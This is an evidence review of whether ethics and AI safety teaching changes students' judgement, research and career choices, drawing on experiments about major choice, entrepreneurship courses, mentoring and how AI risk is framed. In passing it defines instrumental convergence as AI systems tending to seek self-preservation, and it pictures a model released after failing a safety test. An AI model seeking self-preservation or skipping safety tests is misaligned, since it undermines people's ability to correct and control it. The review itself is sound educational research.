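The students in the meat and plagiarism experiments were mostly not training to build technology. Among technical people, the evidence is weaker and more discouraging. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 11 ethical scenarios to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants told to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a leading professional society in computing, made much the same choices as the others. In an announcement from NC State (2018), the researchers' university, Murphy-Hill called keeping the code up to date admirable but said they had found that it did not affect developers' decisions.

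The participants only said what they would do, so the study did not test conduct. But saying the right thing is easier than doing it, so a reminder that fails to change people's answers is unlikely to change their work. However, the sample was too small to rule out a slight effect, and reading a code differs from taking a course. The plagiarism tutorial gave students specific examples and corrected their mistakes, while a professional code consists mostly of general principles that many developers presumably already accept.

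Examples may have made a difference here too. It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a website that summarises software engineering research, notes that the experiment also found, as a side result, that participants who knew of a news story about a particular unethical practice were less likely to say they would do it. Very few people were involved, and those who follow such stories may simply care more about ethics. It would be easy to test this properly by randomly assigning some developers to read a news story and others to read the code.

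Melissa Anderson and her colleagues examined whether researchers who had received ethics training or various kinds of mentoring were less likely to report having behaved in ways that could compromise their research. Their 2007 paper, *What do mentoring and training in the responsible conduct of research have...*, used a national survey of 4,160 early-career and 3,600 mid-career researchers funded by the National Institutes of Health.

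According to Lab Online's *Lecturing on ethics leads to misconduct* (2007), Anderson told a research integrity conference that training made researchers more familiar with policies but had little effect on their attitudes or later misconduct. The article's headline is therefore wrong to say that lecturing leads to misconduct. Mentoring was more strongly related to behaviour, but the direction depended on what the mentor gave advice about. Early-career scientists whose mentors had advised them on ethics and on research itself were less likely to report misbehaviour, while those advised on finances and professional survival were more likely to report it.

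The survey cannot establish whether supervisors who explain how to survive in a competitive field are teaching students to cut corners, perhaps unintentionally. Students in ruthless departments may ask for more advice on survival and also have more reason to misbehave. Conscientious students may seek out supervisors who talk about ethics. The survey could also miss a real benefit of training if trained researchers, like the Virginia Tech engineers, were more willing to admit violations.

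Even so, Anderson's results fit well with what happened elsewhere. Supervisors see students for years and decide whether their work is good enough, so a few hours of training are unlikely to have as much influence. This suggests that introducing a student to a supervisor who takes AI safety seriously might do more than another month of classes.

### Students on work placements

In *Do Embedded Ethics Modules Have Impact Beyond the Classroom?* (2024), Diane Horton and four colleagues in Toronto studied computing students who had taken ethics modules and then gone on industrial or research placements. According to an abstract published by the Embedded Ethics Education Initiative, they asked whether the modules influenced students to recognise ethical issues at work, and whether students who had faced such issues felt that the modules had helped them. They concluded that the modules can have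 both benefits, but that a full answer needs further research.

This evidence is closer than most to what an AI safety course is meant to influence, because the students were doing technical work for an employer. The workplace is also a demanding setting, since Rulifson and Bielefeldt found that internships narrowed some engineering students' sense of social responsibility and made them put more weight on loyalty to the company. If students still think about their ethics modules at work, they have at least retained something after the exam.

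Changes in conduct are hard to assess because the only evidence comes from students' own reports. A student who believes a module helped cannot know how she would have handled the same problem without it. A student who reports no ethical issues may have worked for an employer that did nothing wrong, or may have missed a problem.

The number of students who report an ethical problem on placement depends on both how observant they are and how many encounter one. Suppose 100 students go on placements each year and 40 of them encounter a real problem. If 10 of the 40 notice and report it before the department introduces modules, and 20 do afterwards, the number of reports will double. But reports would also double if students were no more observant than before and 80 of them had encountered a problem. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by comparing students with and without the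 modules who worked for the same employers in the same year.

The University of Toronto has enough students to attempt this. It counted more than 8,000 enrolments in a single academic year in computer science courses with the modules. Researchers could also ask supervisors at work, who do not know which modules a student has taken, whether the student had raised any concerns and what happened next. Raising a concern is a form of conduct, unlike noticing a problem, and someone other than the student can confirm it.

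## Whether a course changes what students later work on

Evaluators of ethics courses rarely find out what students later choose to work on. Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* that most evaluators in computing measure students' satisfaction or awareness instead. The plagiarism and meat experiments measured conduct, but writing an essay or choosing a lunch doesn't commit a student to a research field.

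The closest evidence therefore comes from other subjects. Economists have studied how a course affects students' choice of major at universities where who took which course, and when, was close to random. Others have evaluated courses meant to produce entrepreneurs. A few small surveys cover choices where students had to weigh ethics against money.

### Chance exposure to a subject

Students on the standard timetable at the US Military Academy at West Point take four required courses in their second year: economics, philosophy, American politics and geography. The registrar assigns about half of them to take economics and philosophy in the first semester and the other two in the second, and gives the rest the reverse order. All must choose a major within a four- or five-week period that ends by 11 October of the first semester. In *Timing Matters*, Patterson, Pope and Feudo (2023) used the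 records of 8,777 students to test whether course order affected this choice. The registrar ignored students' characteristics when setting the order, and surveys taken before they arrived showed that the two groups were about equally interested in the subjects.

Students were about twice as likely to choose a major if they were taking a course in it at the time. On average, 5.5% chose the major that matched a course they were taking, compared with 2.6% for a course they would take the following semester. By graduation, about two and a half years later, the figures were 4.9% and 3.5%, so about half of the difference remained.

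All of these students eventually took all four courses, so the study measured the effect of taking a course just before a decision instead of just after it. It cannot show how many students would have chosen economics if they had never taken the course. Students who took a course after the decision could still switch majors, since this required only two signatures and specialised classes did not begin until the third year. Some did, but most did not. Patterson and colleagues suggest that many students stayed with their original choice, a tendency called status quo bias.

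The effect also varied by subject. Economics and geography each gained about 5 percentage points from being taught first, politics gained 1.6, and philosophy gained 0.6, though philosophy's gain had disappeared by graduation.

Patterson and colleagues think the course mainly brought the subject to mind when students had to write something on a form. Taking a course at the time of the decision raised the share who chose the subject by 0.9 percentage points, from about 0.4%, even among students who gave the course one of their lowest ratings and earned one of their lowest grades in it, so students do not seem to have been discovering which subject suited them. Small inconveniences mattered too. The same economists found that students were about 10% less likely to major in a subject if their class in it met at 7:30 in the morning, according to the Maryland Population Research Center's *Pope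 on how majors get chosen*.

An AI safety course may influence more students if they take it shortly before choosing a thesis topic or applying for doctoral programmes. However, some of the students it attracts this way may pick the field only because it is fresh in their minds, and they may be quicker to leave when the work gets difficult.

At the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland, first-year students write a substantial paper in business, economics or law before they choose a major. They rank the three fields, but each discussion group has the same number of places for each field, which is too few for everyone who wants business. A computer program assigns the places one student at a time, and students it reaches after the business places are filled get economics or law. University staff told the researchers that the order was random. The researchers read the program's code and found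 that the order depended on when students had submitted their bids for discussion groups months earlier. But students did not know this, and those assigned to different fields were alike on nearly every characteristic the researchers checked.

*Exposure to academic fields and college major choice* (Fricke, Grogger and Steinmayr, 2018) compared 3,229 students who had all ranked business first, economics second and law third. Those who had to write about economics were 2.7 percentage points more likely to major in it than those who wrote about business, a large difference given that only 5.9% of the group majored in economics. Writing about law raised the share majoring in law by 1.6 points, but this result was less reliable.

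The researchers also compared all first-year students without accounting for their preferences. Those who wrote about economics were 13.5 percentage points more likely to major in it than those who wrote about business. That gap is five times the effect they found among students with the same preferences, mostly because students who already liked economics asked to write about it. A charity that compared the careers of its AI safety participants with those of other students could exaggerate its influence by at least as much, because its participants choose freely whether to join, while St. Gallen's students had only partial control over their topic.

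Fricke and colleagues could not tell whether the effect lasted. At graduation the estimated difference was 1.6 points, with a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so the true difference could have been zero or as large as it was at the start.

Fricke and colleagues did find that the topic students wrote about mattered. Using phrases from an American Economic Association careers video, they separated topics that the public associates with economics, such as monetary policy, from less familiar ones, such as environmental regulation. Students with unfamiliar topics were 3.6 percentage points more likely to major in economics than those who wrote about business. Students with familiar topics were 3.7 points less likely, though there were only about 80 of them. Fricke and colleagues conclude that students learned the subject was broader than they had thought. A student who assumes that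 AI safety consists of philosophical arguments might learn the same about that field from a session spent trying to make a model misbehave, while a student who already knew about such work would learn less.

### Visits and messages

Much shorter contact may also affect a choice of major. *Gender Differences in the Choice of Major* (Porter and Serra, 2020) describes an experiment meant to get more women to study economics at Southern Methodist University in Texas. The researchers asked two female economics students to pick the most inspiring people from a list of former students, and the students' final choices were two women. In spring 2016, the researchers randomly selected 4 of the 10 introductory economics classes. Each of the chosen women visited all four and spent 15 minutes talking about her studies and career. Neither the visitors nor the teachers knew the purpose of the experiment.

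By January 2019, nearly three years later, the visits had raised the share of women majoring in economics by an estimated 8 percentage points, from about 9%. They had no effect on men. Most of the women the visits attracted would otherwise have studied the humanities, which tend to lead to lower pay.

This result depends on very few people. The four classes contained about 130 women, so 8 points corresponds to roughly ten extra economics majors. The women in these classes also included more first-year students and had slightly lower grades than the others. Porter and Serra addressed this as well as they could by comparing each group of classes with the same classes a year earlier, but one unusually enthusiastic group of friends could still have accounted for much of the increase.

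In a later study, *The impacts of same and opposite gender alumni speakers*, Patnaik, Pauley and colleagues (2024) found a smaller effect from 15-minute talks by former students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The talks raised enrolment in the next economics course by about 2 percentage points, compared with 11 points among the women in Porter and Serra's Texas study. Part of the gap arises because the 2-point figure combines men and women, and students responded mainly to speakers of their own gender. In the 2023 version of the paper, female speakers raised women's enrolment by an estimated 40% and male speakers raised men's by 36%. The 40% increase is still well below the doubling that Porter and Serra found.

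In a large experiment in French high schools, summarised by the Innovation Growth Lab, brief visits by women working in science made high-achieving girls more likely to enter selective, male-dominated science and engineering programmes.

A message alone can sometimes change what students choose to study. In an experiment described in the AEA RCT Registry, a database of economics experiments, researchers randomly assigned over 2,000 students to receive either a message about majoring in economics or no message. A message with only basic information raised the share of men who chose economics by 2 percentage points, doubling it. The researchers found no significant effect on women. The students whose choices changed probably had no strong objection to economics and had not thought much about it.

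| Study | What the researchers compared | First effect on choice of major | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterson and colleagues | Taking a course before or after the deadline for choosing | 5.5% against 2.6% | At graduation: 4.9% against 3.5% |
| Fricke and colleagues | Writing a paper on economics or business | +2.7 points for economics | At graduation: +1.6 points, possibly zero |
| Porter and Serra | Classes with and without two visitors | Not reported separately | Nearly three years later: +8 points for women |

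### From a major to safety research

These experiments are good evidence that a brief experience can change what some students study. The effect is usually a few percentage points, and an effect of that size would matter a great deal to a field as small as AI safety.

However, nearly any student can choose to major in economics. A student who wants to do safety research has to persuade a supervisor or an employer, so the same change in preferences would produce fewer changes in work. None of the experiments tested whether students who changed their major went on to different jobs. Patterson and colleagues report which kinds of army job the graduates of each major tended to enter, but not whether the order of the courses affected this. Some of the students who switched to economics may have the same jobs they would have had with a business degree.

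Money was also less of an obstacle in these experiments than it could be in AI safety. West Point pays for its students' education and requires them to serve in the army for five years after graduating, so their choice of major has little effect on their first salary. The women in Texas moved into a better-paid subject. A computing graduate who leaves a commercial job for a small safety charity may have to take a pay cut.

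In some ways, safety research could be an easier choice than a new major. A doctoral student in machine learning can switch from making models faster to testing whether they behave safely without starting another degree. Fricke and colleagues similarly note that the students in their study had only a short step to make from business to economics, and they would expect an economics paper to have less influence on someone who planned to study English. A safety course may therefore change more careers among machine-learning students than among students who would have to learn to program first.

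### Courses meant to produce entrepreneurs

Organisers of entrepreneurship courses, like those of many AI safety courses but unlike those of ordinary economics courses, hope students will take up a particular career. In *The Relationship between Entrepreneurship Education and Entrepreneurial Intentions*, Bae, Qian and colleagues (2014) combined 73 studies of 37,285 people and found a small but statistically significant correlation between taking an entrepreneurship course and intending to start a business. The correlation was no longer significant after they accounted for students' intentions before the course.

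Self-selection alone can produce a small correlation like this. In an invented example, students who already want to start a business are slightly more likely to take the course, with a correlation of 0.2 between earlier intentions and taking it. Earlier intentions also correlate at 0.7 with later ones, because most people's plans change slowly. If the course has no effect, the expected correlation between taking it and later intentions is:

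0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14

An evaluator who surveyed students only after the course might mistake this 0.14 for its effect. Asking about their intentions before the course as well would reveal the error.

This result means that the positive correlation across 73 studies is very weak evidence that entrepreneurship courses recruited anyone. It does not prove that the courses have no effect, because some may encourage students while others discourage them, and an analysis that accounts for earlier intentions can use only studies that measured them. The studies also measured only intentions, and many people who intend to start a business never do.

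In one well-designed study, an entrepreneurship course made students less interested in becoming entrepreneurs. *The impact of entrepreneurship education on entrepreneurship skills and motivation* (Oosterbeek, van Praag and Ijsselstein, 2010) evaluated a programme in which college students set up and run a small company. The college offered the programme at only one of its two locations, and the researchers compared how students at each location changed. Students might have picked a location because of the programme, so the researchers also used the distance from each location to the student's parents' home as an instrument. This distance affects where students enrol but should not otherwise affect how their interest in business changes.

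To see how this works, suppose 80% of students whose parents live closer to the location with the programme enrol there, compared with 20% of the others. Everyone who enrols there takes the programme. If interest in starting a business falls by 0.3 points more in the first group than in the second, the estimated effect of the programme is:

−0.3 ÷ (0.80 − 0.20) = −0.5 points

The division is necessary because only 60% of students enrol somewhere different when they live closer, and the whole 0.3-point difference has to come from those students.

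One study of an entrepreneurship programme found that it did not improve students' entrepreneurial skills. An earlier version of the study, *The Impact of Entrepreneurship Education on Entrepreneurship Competencies and Intentions* (Oosterbeek, van Praag and IJsselstein, 2008), reports that the programme significantly reduced students' intention to become entrepreneurs, according to a summary of the paper. *The Effect of Early Entrepreneurship Education* (Huber, Sloof and Van Praag, 2012) describes a randomised experiment with Dutch primary school children. That programme improved non-cognitive skills useful to entrepreneurs but similarly made the children less likely to want to become entrepreneurs.

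Students may have lost interest because they learned what running a business involves. That could be good for those who would have disliked the work, even though the organisers wanted more entrepreneurs. A realistic AI safety course could likewise put off students who liked the idea of preventing a catastrophe but do not enjoy months of slow experiments. The field might lose little, because some of them would have left anyway. But a course could also drive away people who would have done well, perhaps because it was dull or made the field look harder to enter than it is. Average interest could fall in either case, so the fall alone does not show which kind of student was put off.

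The different results for economics and entrepreneurship may depend on what students already knew. Most first-year students have probably never considered writing about environmental regulation as an economist, so the paper introduced a new option. But most have heard a lot about successful entrepreneurs, so a course on running a company is more likely to correct an overly optimistic view. The St. Gallen result fits this explanation, since familiar topics there seemed to put students off economics, but none of these studies was designed to test it. If it is right, AI safety courses will recruit fewer people as the subject becomes better known, because more students will arrive with an opinion of it.

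### Accepting corporate money

Funding is one of the few research choices that instructors have tried to influence directly through an ethics course. At the University of Bath in England, 15 doctoral students and 5 research staff attended a two-and-a-half-hour online session on how companies influence science. The trainers presented published evidence that corporate funding can affect every step of the research process, and gave participants a self-assessment tool for weighing partnerships with companies. Participants also discussed fictionalised funding proposals based on real agreements.

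In *Developing and evaluating an educational intervention on conflicts of interest*, 16 of the 20 participants completed all three surveys. Their median willingness to accept corporate funding fell after the session but had returned to its starting level three months later. The lower end of the answers had dropped slightly by then, so any lasting change was probably towards refusing the money. But neither the immediate change nor the later one was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for making two comparisons with the starting answers. The study does not establish a lasting change in either direction. With 16 people it could easily have missed one, since the researchers estimated that they had only a 73% chance of detecting even a large effect.

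The participants were also unusual. They had volunteered, and 14 of the 20 worked in the health department, where the tobacco and food industries' influence on research is a familiar problem. One wrote that colleagues already saw accepting corporate money as highly unethical, so the training only reinforced that belief. The session might have had more influence on engineers, whose departments often depend on corporate funding and discuss its risks less.

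Three months later, participants gave practical reasons for not using what they had learned. Of the 17 who answered, 8 said they had had no opportunity to apply it, 7 cited a lack of support from supervisors or colleagues, and 6 a lack of support from the university. One had tried to apply it but found that their supervisor did not share their concerns. Some participants who had received corporate funding, or had worked with people who had, said it had paid for research they could not otherwise have done. A doctoral student may decide that a company's money is risky but have no other way to finish a project, which is one reason mentors can matter more than training.

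### Computing students looking for jobs

Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about where they looked for jobs, a choice nearly every computing student has to make. They told participants that the survey would help teachers understand students' preferences, and raised ethical issues only after asking where participants had applied. This should have reduced the temptation to give virtuous answers.

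Participants ranked six named considerations and could add one of their own. A lower number means a higher priority:

| Consideration | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Pay | 2.31 |
| Professional development | 3.26 |
| Work–life balance | 3.38 |
| Location | 3.47 |
| Workplace culture | 4.09 |
| Ethical concerns | 5.01 |

Of the 90 final-year students and recent graduates, 65% had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, though the separate figures for the two countries imply a share closer to 70%.

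Many participants had ethical concerns about employers. Thirty percent were concerned or strongly concerned about a company using their work for military purposes, though almost half did not mind. The researchers then looked for participants whose applications conflicted with their concerns. If someone who worried about privacy had applied to a company with a poor privacy record, the survey showed them examples of what the company had done. Only 55% of these participants said the information made them less likely to apply. About a fifth of those who would not change their decision said pay and prestige outweighed their concerns, and others thought every large company did such things.

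The survey cannot show whether ethics courses affect students' choice of employer, because all of the participants attended universities that taught some AI ethics and there was no comparison group without that teaching. Similar students who had not been taught AI ethics might have ranked ethical concerns even lower, or the same.

A ranking also does not show how much each consideration matters. Someone may rank ethics last because all the employers she is considering seem acceptable, and still refuse to work for one that is not. Applying to a large technology company does not necessarily show indifference to ethics either. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, which employs AI safety researchers, so a student could apply there because a safety course persuaded her to work on safety.

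The courses may not have tried to influence what students later work on. Abdalla and colleagues examined ethics syllabuses from the six universities with the most participants, and only one explicitly treated students as future workers with responsibilities. Several used industry scandals as case studies, but a student can learn what went wrong at a company without discussing whether to work for one like it. A fairer test would compare students from a course that covers job choices with students from an otherwise similar course that does not.

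The survey also found that students underestimated how much their peers cared. Although 30% were concerned about military uses of their work, students estimated that only 17% of people in their field were. The gap was wider for privacy, where 22% had strong concerns but students estimated that 1% of people in their field did. A student who thinks nobody else cares may keep quiet in an interview or assume that a more responsible employer is impossible to find. A reading group could correct that belief in one session by polling its members anonymously, though nobody has tested whether this would change where they apply. Members would also need to remember that people who join a safety group care more than most.

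### Pay and available jobs

Money is an obvious alternative to teaching for influencing careers, and Patterson and colleagues cite earlier studies in which financial incentives changed students' choice of major. They add that many of the policies that work are expensive; changing the order of two courses costs almost nothing.

Pay can also determine how much difference a course makes. In an invented example, students vary in how much salary they would give up to work on AI safety. The average is $10,000 a year, and the amounts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $20,000. A course persuades every student to give up $5,000 more. Each student has an offer of a safety job and accepts it if the pay cut is no larger than they are willing to take:

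| Pay cut | Accept without the course | Accept after the course | Effect of the course (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 2.3% | 4.0% | +1.7 |
| $30,000 | 15.9% | 22.7% | +6.8 |

The course changes students' attitudes by the same amount in both rows, but it changes four times as many careers when the pay cut is smaller. In this example, reducing the pay cut by $20,000 has a larger effect than the course. It also costs much more, because the employer must pay the extra $20,000 every year to everyone who accepts, including those who would have taken the job for less. Some real safety jobs, particularly at large AI companies, involve no pay cut. For those jobs, a student's skills and the number of vacancies are likely to matter more.

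Students' explanations suggest that having any job offer can matter more than the salary. In the survey by Abdalla and colleagues, Canadian participants often described being desperate for work, while Americans more often mentioned high pay and career progress. One participant said they would take an internship "from Satan" to avoid becoming homeless. Such answers may be exaggerated, but it is harder for graduates to turn down a job when they have no other offers.

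Abdalla and colleagues argue that ethics teaching will probably have the most influence when students have real alternatives. They suggest more support for people who take jobs in government, charities or public-interest technology, similar to the loan forgiveness some lawyers get for entering public service. For AI safety, the equivalent might be a paid research placement or a grant that covers a doctoral student's salary while they change topics. A supervisor may be more willing to approve a safety project that has its own funding.

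The same course could therefore produce very different results in different years. If it ends when several laboratories are hiring, interested students can act on their interest at once. If it ends during a hiring freeze, they may take other jobs and gradually lose touch with the field, even though they had learned and cared just as much by the end of the course.

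## Teaching method and framing

Teachers can choose how to teach AI safety and how to frame it, but they cannot control how many laboratories are hiring. Most evidence on teaching methods comes from research-integrity courses. The evidence on framing comes from surveys and short experiments with AI researchers and the public.

### Discussing a case or facing it yourself

Katsarov and colleagues sorted the courses in their meta-analysis by how students dealt with ethical problems. Theoretical courses gave students no concrete problems to work on. In deliberative courses, students discussed cases but did not consider the emotions and pressures that affect people's decisions. In practical courses, students used methods such as role play or an interactive novel to work out how they would handle a problem themselves, including its emotional side.

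A class might study an engineer who released a language model after it failed a safety test. In a deliberative course, students would debate whether she was right, while in a practical course, each student might have to tell a classmate playing the manager that the release must wait, then discuss why that was hard to say.

The table gives the average effects in standard deviations, with the number of results in brackets:

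| Type of course | Knowledge | Judgement | Attitude, sensitivity and behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | 0.53 (8) | Too few results | 0.30 (8) |
| Deliberative | 0.48 (12) | 0.13 (12) | 0.49 (11) |
| Practical | 1.01 (8) | 0.63 (11) | 0.69 (5) |

The gap for judgement would surprise many teachers. In a European survey of 99 research-integrity teachers, half said discussing cases was the best approach.

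Former students also seem to remember practical exercises. Mazzola and colleagues asked people who had taken Virginia Tech's ethics elective, some more than a decade earlier, to name its most meaningful assignments. Their top choice was a role play in which they led a government agency and answered to the public during a water crisis. Students are more likely to use what they remember, but a memorable exercise does not necessarily teach more.

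Courses of more than 20 hours had an average effect of 0.72 on attitude, sensitivity and behaviour combined, compared with 0.34 for courses under 5 hours. The effect did not grow steadily with length, since courses of 10 to 20 hours averaged only 0.36. Katsarov and colleagues did not adjust these figures for other differences between the courses.

Teaching formal rules, such as authorship guidelines, mainly helped students know the rules. For knowledge, courses in which students applied the rules averaged 0.81, compared with 0.43 for courses that covered them superficially. For judgement, courses in which students applied the rules averaged 0.37, compared with 1.08 for courses that left them out, but the 1.08 comes from only three results. Katsarov and colleagues suggest that students think less hard when a teacher gives them the answer first, and that some resist conclusions they did not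 reach themselves.

They also say that courses without applied rules tended to be the most effective overall. The unadjusted averages for attitude, sensitivity and behaviour do not fit that claim, at 0.64 for courses that applied rules and 0.47 for courses that had none. Teachers have some reason to wait until students have tried the problem before introducing the rules, but little reason to omit them.

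### Why these comparisons are not experiments

The teachers of these courses chose for themselves whether to use role play or case discussion, and those who run a good role play may be better teachers in other ways too. Katsarov and colleagues wanted to account for teachers' expertise but could not, because very few studies described it.

That omission could matter a great deal. In an invented example, the method makes no difference at all. Every course with a skilled teacher improves judgement by 0.7, and every other course improves it by 0.1. Skilled teachers run 9 of the 11 practical courses but only 1 of the 12 deliberative ones:

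practical average = (9 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.1) ÷ 11 = 0.59

deliberative average = (1 × 0.7 + 11 × 0.1) ÷ 12 = 0.15

These are close to the real averages of 0.63 and 0.13. Real teachers are unlikely to fall into such distinct groups, so skill probably explains only part of the gap.

The researchers adjusted for features that the studies reported, and practical teaching still had an advantage. But they tried hundreds of statistical models and kept those that fitted best. With only 23 results for judgement, some models will fit well by chance. The model they chose explained 98% of the variation between studies. It put the advantage of practical courses at 1.10, more than double the unadjusted gap of 0.50, so the estimate depends heavily on the choice of model and is imprecise.

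Averages from so few studies can also be erratic. Courses that used one to three teaching methods averaged 0.74 for judgement, those with four to six averaged 0.07, and those with seven to nine averaged 0.60. There is no obvious reason why four to six methods would work so much worse than fewer or more.

Even so, practical courses had the highest average on every kind of outcome, and their advantage remained when the researchers left out individual studies. Practical teaching is therefore the best-supported method, although its true advantage for judgement is probably below half a standard deviation. The evidence for adding more practice is weaker. The number of cases a course covered made no significant difference, and in the randomised trial with doctoral students, monthly exercises did not increase their reported use of what they had learned.

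Katsarov and colleagues call for randomised trials in which both groups take the same course with one difference, such as whether students do the exercises alone or together. A department with several parallel classes could test role play this way in a single term.

### Embedded, stand-alone and compulsory teaching

In reviews of test scores, separate courses do better. According to an abstract on the Online Ethics Center's website, the 2009 meta-analysis by Antes and her colleagues found that the more successful programmes were seminars outside the standard curriculum. These programmes were also interactive, used cases and let students practise, so the separate timetable may not be why they succeeded. A separate course also has time for more topics, which is an advantage on a broad test.

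Embedding ethics in technical courses is meant to help students consider ethics when nobody asks them to. Grosz and colleagues noticed at Harvard that even students committed to ethical reasoning quickly lost sight of it during a technical design task, so they wanted students to practise ethical reasoning and technical work together. In the machine-learning module, for instance, students had to design a fair hiring algorithm and defend their choices. Grosz and colleagues advise that the assignment should count towards the grade, and that the computer science professor should attend the session and return to the issue later in the course. They base this advice on running a pilot and did not compare modules with and without these features.

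Two studies of academic honesty suggest that teaching works better when it is linked to students' own work. The online tutorial that cut plagiarism by about two-thirds was part of courses where students were about to submit essays. *Can Online Academic Integrity Instruction Affect University Students' Perceptions* describes a short integrity course in New Zealand that was not tied to any other course or programme. It had modest effects, if any, on students' perceptions and behaviour, and the researchers think students did not apply what they learned to their other work. The universities and materials also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

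An experiment in China provides stronger evidence that embedded teaching can improve judgement. In *Information ethics education and artificial intelligence ethical judgment among university students*, Qi (2026) randomly assigned 16 classes to either ordinary lessons or four weekly 90-minute sessions on AI ethics within an existing course. In the ethics sessions, students discussed dilemmas in small groups, practised disclosing their use of AI, and held a debate. Before and after the module, students wrote answers to six dilemmas about using AI in their studies, such as whether to upload other people's material to an AI tool. Two raters scored the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which class each student was in.

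The module raised scores by 0.35 points, or about 0.7 standard deviations. Four weeks later, the difference was 0.23 points. The same instructors taught both kinds of class, so better teachers cannot explain the result. But students answered the same six dilemmas each time, and the ordinary lessons had no comparable discussions. The experiment compared embedded ethics discussions with no ethics teaching, so it cannot show whether embedding works better than a separate course or discussion works better than a lecture.

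The main promise of embedding ethics in technical courses is that students will carry ethical reasoning into later technical work. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026), a position paper in favour of such teaching, acknowledges that this seems to be untested in theoretical computer science courses.

In *This Applies to the Real World*, Jarzemsky, Paup and Fiesler (2023) showed 16 students at an American university a programming assignment that ended with a reflection on ethics. All but two thought the reflection belonged in a computer science class. However, some would have preferred a separate ethics course, and others expected to treat the written part as an easy way to raise their grade.

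Departments also have to choose whether to make attendance compulsory. In Katsarov's data, volunteers gained more knowledge, but there was no significant difference in judgement after adjustment. The number of students reached also matters. As a hypothetical example, if a compulsory session led 1% of 400 students to try a safety project, it would produce four new projects, while a voluntary course that led 10% of its 20 students to do so would produce two. A compulsory session can therefore achieve more in total even if its effect on each student is much weaker. A separate voluntary course can serve students who want to go further.

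### What machine-learning researchers find persuasive

Courses can present AI safety as a technical problem, a way to avert catastrophe, or a response to harm that AI is already causing. Organisers often choose between these framings by guessing what technical people will find convincing.

Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, asked 28 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences to rate several introductions to AI safety on how much they liked them, how far they agreed with them and how informative they were. The researchers preferred technical pieces written by and for machine-learning researchers. A blog series by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt came first, while essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, which are popular among people already concerned about AI risk, did badly. The researchers often complained that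 the materials were too philosophical, speculative or focused on fear, and had too little empirical evidence.

Readers of the results pointed out that Steinhardt's series barely mentions the danger of catastrophe, so researchers may have liked it because it contained little to dispute. An article unrelated to AI risk could have won for the same reason. One reader guessed that most researchers would finish Steinhardt's posts and continue their careers unaffected, and another suggested asking researchers how much each piece had changed their minds. A third wondered whether researchers were mostly responding to the writers' status, which organisers could test by swapping the names on the articles. Gates agreed that they had no data on what researchers thought after reading different kinds of material. The ratings also date from 2022, and complaints about speculation may be less common now that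 AI is far more capable.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came closer to measuring persuasion. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) He surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, mostly academics, and randomly assigned each of them one of four short readings:

- an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the difficulty of controlling advanced AI;
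- Bill Joy's warning about the dangers of new technologies, which is mainly about other fields;
- Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of rapid AI progress in the near future;
- a WIRED article about AI misuse that did not mention existential risk, as a baseline.

The participating researchers rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", before and after reading. They found Russell's excerpt the most convincing, but none of the four readings changed their beliefs significantly, and all had similar effects.

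Framing may still matter despite this result. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. With groups of that size, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two texts only if the difference is at least 0.85 standard deviations, which would be very large for a reading of less than five minutes. About 90% of the people Field emailed did not take part, and those who did may already have had firm opinions.

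Field suspects that researchers doubt the risks because they don't know the safety literature. People who knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation, were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation in their answers, and people who are worried about AI have more reason to learn such terms. If unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, the readings on AI risk might have changed more minds, although a few pages are a poor test of what a full course could do.

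Neither study measured whether anyone later changed projects. A researcher may enjoy an article, agree with it and even worry more about AI, yet carry on with the same work. An organiser who chooses readings by their ratings will probably get better feedback and fewer dropouts, but it is unknown whether more participants will become safety researchers.

### Existential risk and present harms

Critics of the catastrophic framing fear that it distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing.

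The warnings about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In one experiment, people who had read the warnings rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and there was no such drop in a larger follow-up. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

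This is good evidence that a few headlines do not crowd out the public's other worries about AI. It is much weaker evidence about research choices, because people can worry about many problems at once, but a doctoral student usually writes only one thesis and cannot spend the same years on both catastrophic risk and biased hiring software. To find out whether safety courses draw people away from topics like hiring software, researchers would have to ask what each student would otherwise have studied.

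### The case for each framing

A technical framing suits the preferences Gates and Burns found, and it gives students an obvious next step, such as running a test or improving a safeguard. It also reflects what most safety researchers do. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of 2,182 safety papers, found that abstracts mostly describe what a model does, such as producing harmful output. Only 28 papers (1.3%) dealt with catastrophic risk.

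A purely technical framing does not explain why anyone should choose safety over another interesting problem. It may also encourage the belief that technology alone can solve social problems. Padiyath and colleagues found this belief to be stronger among people who had taken an ethics course. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) cites explainable AI, the attempt to make AI systems show how they reach their decisions, as a cautionary precedent. Researchers developed technical methods assuming that explanations would help users, but later experiments found that explanations could lead people to rely too much on AI and make worse decisions.

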